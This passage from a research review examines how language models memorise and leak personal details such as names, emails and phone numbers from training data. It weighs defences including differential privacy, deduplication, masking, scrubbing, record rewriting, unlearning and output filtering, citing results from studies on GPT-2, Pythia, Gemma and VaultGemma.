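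When Lukas and colleagues trained with differential privacy at ε = 8, the share of names they could extract from the 774-million-parameter model fell from 23% to 3% for the court cases, from 14% to 6.5% for the reviews and from 7% to 2.3% for the emails. Names that occurred only once in the training data never leaked from the differentially private models.

An attacker with more information still had some success. When the team hid a name in a court case and gave the attacker 100 candidates, the attacker picked the right one 70% of the time using the ordinary model and 8% of the time using the private model. A random guess would be right 1% of the time.

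The private model trained on the Enron emails never produced a real phone number, but it did produce real email addresses, even though these were just as long in tokens. Lukas and colleagues note that email addresses are usually based on the person's name. The model may therefore have guessed some of them in the way Luo and colleagues describe.

With differential privacy at ε = 5, Noor and colleagues extracted none of the planted details in 9,600 attempts, which covered all four models, three training runs and every frequency up to 50 copies. Drawing ten answers per detail instead of taking the most probable one did not extract any either. They also extracted none at ε = 3 or ε = 8, where they tested details with 1, 10 and 50 copies.

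Clipping without noise was much less reliable. At ten copies, it cut the extraction rate for Llama 3.2 1B from 64% to 2%, but at 50 copies both that model and Gemma 2 still leaked every detail. Gemma 3 leaked more at 50 copies with clipping than without it (83% versus 62%).

The formal guarantee covers one record at a time, so it does not explain the absence of leaks at 50 copies. The bound weakens as more records contain the same detail, and for k records the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With 50 copies and ε = 5 this is e²⁵⁰, which is too large to limit leakage in practice. The absence of leaks is an experimental finding that a stronger attack might overturn.

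Lukas and colleagues describe the same weakness differently. Differential privacy hides who contributed a record, but a record can also be about someone else. If several people write that Jane Doe has cancer, the guarantee protects each writer, but the model may still learn her diagnosis from their combined records.

Differential privacy's guarantee also covers only the training stage where developers apply it. VaultGemma's developers used differential privacy in its initial training, but after ordinary fine-tuning the model leaked 46% of the details that appeared 50 times.

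Protection came at a high price in accuracy. On the task of relating two sentences, which has three possible answers, differential privacy at ε = 5 lowered accuracy as follows:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 54% | 32% |

VaultGemma did no better than random choice, so unsurprisingly it memorised nothing. Gemma 2 is more informative because it still learned the task and leaked no planted details. When the team chose the settings for each model separately, the losses were smaller for Gemma 2 (from 87% to 79%) and Gemma 3 (from 81% to 72%), but about as large as before for Llama 3.2 and VaultGemma. In the study by Lukas and colleagues, perplexity on new court cases rose from 9 to 14.

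### Text that resurfaces later in training

Testing a finished model may not reveal everything it has stored. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked passages that occurred once, early in training, in deduplicated data. They used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and Amber, an open model with 7 billion. They kept only passages that file compression shrank by about a fifth or less, which excluded simple lists and repeated phrases.

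At each saved stage of training, researchers gave the model 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the true next 64 tokens. The models never came close to reproducing most passages. For the passages they did memorise, the number of edits rose and fell with no overall trend. Some needed more than 50 edits at one stage and fewer than ten at a later one, although the model had not trained on them again in between.

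Duan and colleagues suspected that the model had already memorised the passages and that further training had only shifted its parameters enough for it to output them. To test this, they added a little random noise to the parameters of the earlier version of the model and prompted it again. They did this 200 times for each passage and kept the best result. The altered models reproduced many of the passages that would resurface later, but not passages the model had yet to train on. Drawing 200 answers from the unaltered model did not recover the resurfacing passages.

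The hidden passages were still detectable because the model's loss on them was clearly lower than on other text. Adding noise to a model's parameters requires more than query access, but anyone who downloads an open model can do it. If a developer trains a model further after testing it, the released version may also reproduce text that the test did not find.

The study is less informative about personal details. It measures passages of 64 tokens, several times the length of a phone number. It also counts two passages as repeats only if they share at least 30 tokens in a row, so text with many slightly altered copies can pass as unique. Duan and colleagues' examples include an automatic reply from an Ubuntu Linux help channel and a blog's disclaimer. Websites and bots often reuse such text with small changes, so the search may have missed some copies, as Huang and colleagues found with other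 Pythia sequences.

Leybzon's 2024 master's thesis, *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting*, found similar rises and falls in memorisation in OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model. Leybzon tested 1.2 million 64-token sequences from Dolma, a heavily deduplicated dataset, at 112 stages of training. Three-quarters of the way through training, the model could complete 4,722 sequences that it had failed to complete at the previous stage. It had been able to complete all but 129 of these at some earlier point.

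Leybzon also had a language model sort the sequences by type. Contact details made up 0.48% of a random sample but 1.59% of the sequences the finished model had memorised. The sorting was imperfect, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Many of the contact details that stayed memorised for most of training were in templated text, which suggests at least the wording around them was repeated.

### Missed repeats and single copies

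The planting experiment suggests that most of the leaks Maricato found did not come from details that occurred once. With one copy and three passes through a small dataset, three of the four models leaked nothing and the fourth leaked 0.8%. The Pythia models were trained on far more text, with only one or one and a half passes, so a single copy should have had even less effect. Yet the largest Pythia model in the test leaked the identifiers of 16.6% of the documents.

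Guesses account for some of that gap, and repeats that deduplication missed probably account for much of the rest. The Pile's deduplication compared only whole documents, so an address that appeared in hundreds of otherwise different files would have stayed in all of them. This would explain why code leaked most, why the two versions of the model leaked largely the same identifiers, and why the models reproduced addresses from prose that they could not otherwise continue.

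The evidence for this explanation is indirect. A direct test would count how many times each of the 83 leaked identifiers occurs in the deduplicated Pile and compare those counts with the counts for identifiers that did not leak. Maricato's analysis doesn't break the identifiers down by count. If most of the leaked ones occur only once, guessing or memorisation from a single copy would have to explain far more of the leaks than the other studies suggest.

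Models can memorise details from a single copy under some conditions. When Noor and colleagues chose training settings for each model separately, they extracted 0.3% of the details with one copy from Llama 3.2, 4.4% from VaultGemma, 7.4% from Gemma 2 and 30% from Gemma 3. The Gemma 3 figure had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across training runs. Fine-tuning usually repeats the dataset several times, so a detail that occurs once in the data may come up repeatedly in training. The risk from single copies is therefore probably greatest when a company fine-tunes a model on a small collection of its own records, such as customer emails.

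## Protections for short details beyond deduplication

Email addresses and phone numbers follow standard formats, so a developer can search the training data for them and count how often each one appears, whatever text surrounds it.

### Removing repeats of the detail itself

Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, tried two ways of handling repeated addresses in 10,000 Enron emails, which contain 24,480 different addresses. The most common address occurs 879 times. Their version of deduplication deletes email headers that contain a repeated address and keeps the body. Their alternative, masking, leaves the first occurrence of each address unchanged and replaces every later one with an invented address of the same form. It keeps one part of the address (first name, last name or domain) and picks the other two at random, so kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org.

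They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on each version of the data. They then gave the models the openings of 16,000 ordinary web pages and searched the output for real Enron addresses. The figures are averages over 30 stages of training:

| Fine-tuning data | Addresses leaked | Cut in leakage | Perplexity on new Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.308% | – | 6.43 |
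| Repeated addresses masked | 0.049% | 80.81% | 6.80 (up 5.73%) |
| Headers with repeated addresses removed | 0.084% | 69.38% | 7.96 (up 23.85%) |

The cuts do not follow exactly from the first column, probably because Joshi and Smith averaged the cut at each stage. The average number of leaked addresses fell from about 75 to 12 with masking and to 21 with deduplication.

Masking did better on both measures, but the perplexity comparison is biased in its favour. The test emails presumably have headers like those in the original data, and a model trained on few headers will predict them badly. On Wikipedia text and general web pages, the deduplicated model had the lowest perplexity of the three.

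Both methods leave one true copy of each address, and Noor and colleagues could extract planted details from a single copy under some training settings. Joshi and Smith also tested only accidental leakage, since none of their prompts came from the emails. An attacker who knows the text before an address would probably extract more. With masking, an invented address may also belong to a real person. If applied to phone numbers, either method would cut a public helpline's number to one copy, which the model would probably never learn.

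### Scrubbing

Scrubbing also removes the copy that deduplication leaves. Software finds personal details in the training data and replaces every occurrence with a placeholder or an invented value. Fixed patterns can catch most email addresses, but names require a detector, a model trained to recognise them in context.

Lukas and colleagues scrubbed their court cases before fine-tuning GPT-2, both alone and in combination with differential privacy at ε = 8:

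| | Ordinary | Scrubbed | Differentially private | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names extracted | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Right name picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Membership inference score (0.5 is chance) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity on new cases | 9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

The zero leak counts probably overstate the protection. The team used name-recognition software both to scrub the data and to look for leaks, so a name the software missed would stay in the data and go uncounted if the model leaked it. Scrubbing also leaves the rest of each sentence intact, so an attacker can often still tell whether a case was in the training data.

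The usual measure of a detector is its recall, the share of real details it finds. Lukas and colleagues cite recall of 97% for names and 80% for care unit numbers in clinical text. If a person's name appears on ten pages and misses are random, a detector with 97% recall finds all ten mentions about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). With 80% recall, it does so about 11% of the time. Real misses are probably not random, since a detector that misses an unusual name once is likely to miss it again, which would leave a few people with almost no protection while most are fully protected.

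Current detectors still miss many personal details in some categories. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares several detectors, each adjusted to a false-alarm rate of 0.25% on chatbot conversations. Fastino's GLiNER2 found 30% of driver's licence numbers by the test set's original labels and 87% by a second set, which the paper calls constitutional. For passport numbers, it found 51% and 94%. The paper's own detector found 60% and 95% of licence numbers and 88% and 99% of passport numbers. The gap between the two sets of labels suggests that people disagree on what counts as a licence number, which makes any single recall figure hard to interpret.

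A more sensitive detector also deletes more harmless text. OpenAI (2026) lets users adjust the sensitivity of its Privacy Filter, a free detector small enough to run on a laptop. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an outside evaluation on 32 datasets in 14 languages, reports that the filter sorts details into eight categories. According to the evaluation's introduction, companies handling support tickets in French, German or Spanish previously had no principled guidance on how well the filter would work.

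Scrubbing can also damage a model's answers. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on medical and legal data after scrubbing with Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft. When an answer called for a personal detail, the model trained on scrubbed medical data left a bare placeholder in 35.7% of cases, while the ordinary model never did. Presidio also often replaced the names and addresses of hospitals and law firms with the placeholder for a person or a date.

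### Rewriting whole records

A detector misses any secret that falls outside its categories. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* with 5,000 artificial patient records. They added 100 invented patients, each taking a drug with a made-up name such as Mabsartinib, and repeated their records between 1 and 64 times. They then fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 20 billion parameters, and measured how strongly each predicted the drug name from the rest of the record or from a question about the patient.

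OpenAI's filter is designed to remove names, phone numbers and addresses, so scrubbing with it left the drug names in the records, and they leaked about as much as they did with no protection. The experiment did not measure leakage of phone numbers.

The team then had a language model paraphrase every record before training. When they also told it to replace rare or distinctive details with plausible fictional ones, leakage stayed low even at 64 copies. Models fine-tuned on these rewritten records predicted new records almost as well as models trained on the originals. Differential privacy at ε = 8 also limited leakage from repeated records, but it reduced the models' abilities more.

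Rewriting may protect even repeated details because the language model processed each copy separately. If it produced a different substitute each time, the target model would have no single string to memorise.

This method requires running a language model over every record, and it makes some of the training data false. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the method replaces the invented drug with imatinib, a leukaemia drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay. A hospital would have to decide whether to train a model on such records. The method also has no formal guarantee, and the evidence comes from one training run per setting, with 20 invented patients at each number of copies.

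Zhao and colleagues also tested Goldfish loss, which leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of the training objective so that the model does not learn complete passages. It protected the drug names poorly. It may be even weaker for a phone number that appears on unrelated pages, because the choice of omitted tokens depends on the surrounding text. Identical records lose the same tokens each time, but a number on ten different pages could lose different digits on each, so the model would still train on every digit.

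### Differential privacy and its unit

Unlike scrubbing, differential privacy does not require anyone to find the details first. But its guarantee covers one record at a time, and the developer must choose what counts as a record, such as one document, one fixed-length sequence of tokens or everything from one user.

Ignoring the small allowance δ, the guarantee means that studying a model can change an attacker's odds by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 148 when ε = 5. If the attacker starts with odds of one in a million that a certain page was in the training data, those odds can rise to at most about 148 in a million.

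The guarantee weakens to e^(kε) when k records share a phone number, and the allowance δ grows too. If the datasets D and D′ differ in k records, the standard rule gives

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^(kε) · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With k = 10 and ε = 5, kε is 50 and the factor rises from 148 to about 5 × 10²¹. At a common setting of δ = 10⁻⁵, the last term is also far greater than 1, so the formula sets no limit, because no probability can exceed 1. A direct analysis of the training method can give a tighter bound than this general rule, but the guarantee still weakens quickly as the number of copies grows.

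To protect ten records together at about ε = 5, the developer would need roughly ε = 0.5 for each one, which takes much more noise. Lukas and colleagues point out that developers often do not know how many records share a detail, and that planning for the worst case badly harms the model.

The protection seems to hold up better in practice than the formula suggests, since Noor and colleagues extracted nothing at ε = 5 even after 50 copies. The reason may be that the noise keeps a model from learning even facts that are repeated many times. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place, and varied how often each fact occurred. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once in each of its 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below,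 it learned none of the facts, even those that occurred 60 times per pass (900 times in all).

Enough noise can therefore suppress repeated strings as well as rare ones. But the training method treats private phone numbers and useful facts the same way, so the model loses both.

### VaultGemma's guarantee and its cost

VaultGemma is the largest open language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy, according to *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on the model. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model on the same mix of 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

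Repeated sequences count as separate units under this guarantee. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times to give better sources more weight. By the general rule, the factor for seven copies is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, compared with about 7 for a single copy. At 13 copies, the term that contains δ passes 1 and the rule gives no protection. It would also give no protection to a phone number on 13 otherwise unrelated pages.

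The developers also tested the model on about a million training samples, giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some. This is good evidence about long passages, but the test does not cover short details inside otherwise new text.

The protection made VaultGemma less capable. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 of the same size scored 40%. On an easy science test, VaultGemma scored 52% and Gemma 3 scored 71%. VaultGemma's developers judged it roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier.

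Ramesh and colleagues found a similar gap when they had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, scored 39.1%, although its training data predated the articles.

### Why deduplication and differential privacy need each other

Kandpal and colleagues argue that deduplication is still necessary when a developer uses differential privacy, because many copies of the same text can have a large combined effect on the model. Deduplication reduces the number of copies, which restores much of the privacy guarantee. Differential privacy then limits what the model can learn from the remaining copy.

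Combining deduplication with differential privacy works for a licence or a news story, but not for a phone number in the contact line of ten unrelated pages, because deduplication leaves all ten copies in place. The developer may report ε = 5 without knowing that the value for that phone number is closer to 50.

Deduplication can weaken the privacy guarantee even when it works as intended. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that deduplication makes the treatment of one person's record depend on another's. Suppose two records nearly match and the program deletes both. Someone who contributed one of them, and later finds no trace of it in the model, can infer that the other was in the original data.

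In a test on image classifiers, the attacker could add a few images to the training data. When deduplication deleted all exact copies, the attacker correctly identified 98% of the targeted training images, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Without deduplication, the best attack identified about 6%.

The same dependence breaks the usual analysis of differential privacy, which assumes that changing one record changes only one record in the training data. With deduplication, a single record can determine whether hundreds of others remain. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained models with stated ε values of 1, 1.5 and 3, the true values for the whole process were at least 7.5, 17 and 22.

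These figures come from an attacker who deliberately planted 256 near-copies of one image, so ordinary data would leak less. But differential privacy is meant to hold in the worst case, so a correct guarantee would have to cover deduplication and training together. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication because they consider leaving duplicates in the data far riskier.

Masking repeated addresses creates the same dependence, because one person's email keeps its address only if no earlier email contains it. Scrubbing avoids the problem if the detector treats each record separately and was not trained on the same data. A developer who wants a formal guarantee therefore has a reason to prefer scrubbing to deduplication for short details.

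### Teaching a fine-tuned model to withhold names

Developers can also protect short details during or after fine-tuning. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods for doing this, partly on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. The models learned to write follow-up plans, so patients' names appeared only in the input and were irrelevant to the task.

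Besides differential privacy, the team tried unlearning, which trains a finished model to give chosen details less probability, and a regularisation method that has a similar effect during fine-tuning. The fourth method was preference optimisation, which trains the finished model to prefer text with masked names to the original.

To test for leaks, they gave Llama 3.2 1B the text before each name and the name's first letter. The figures are averages over several training runs, and task quality is on a scale from 0 to 1:

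| Method | Correct names produced | Different names among them | Task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 14.0 | 0.719 |
| Differential privacy | 27.3 | 13.0 | 0.701 |
| Unlearning | 29.0 | 13.8 | 0.700 |
| Preference optimisation | 31.0 | 13.0 | 0.721 |

Regularisation is missing from these averages. In a single run it made leakage far worse, with 6,841 correct names against 91 for ordinary fine-tuning.

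Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods cut direct memorisation by only about 40%. This probably understates the methods' effect, because the original Llama model produced 25 correct names, 15 of them different, before any training on the summaries. With the first letter as a hint, a model can guess common German names, and no defence against memorisation can prevent that. Differential privacy removed almost 90% of the leakage that fine-tuning added to this baseline.

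The best method also depended on the size of the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, preference optimisation cut the number of correct names from 48 to 3, while the number was 50 with differential privacy. However, preference optimisation may only have trained the model not to output names, and Szep and colleagues do not claim to have tried every kind of attack.

In one study, the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. This conflicts with the planting experiments, where more copies clearly meant more leakage. Names the model guessed rather than memorised may partly explain the weak relationship, and the researchers suspect that a name's context and usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency.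 If so, removing repeated names may protect fewer people than removing repeated phone numbers.

### Filtering the output

A company that runs its model as a service can check each answer before the user receives it and block text that matches the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues built a filter to study this method. It blocks any run of 20 tokens that occurs in the training set. A phone number is shorter than that, so it would pass unless the words around it also matched.

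Such a filter can also reveal what it is meant to hide. If a model refuses to produce a text that it would otherwise have written, the refusal is evidence that the text was in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used this effect to recover about 90% of 1,000 secret cryptographic keys from a test system. The model had never trained on the keys, which were only in the filter's list.

Other filters use the same sort of detectors as scrubbing to find personal details of any kind. They do not need a list of the training data, but they miss whatever the detectors miss and also block details that the user has a right to see. When Lukas and colleagues masked names in the output of their ordinary model, its perplexity on court cases rose from 9 to 14, the same as with differential privacy.

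An output filter also leaves the model itself unchanged, so anyone with a copy, such as a user of an open model, can run it without the filter.
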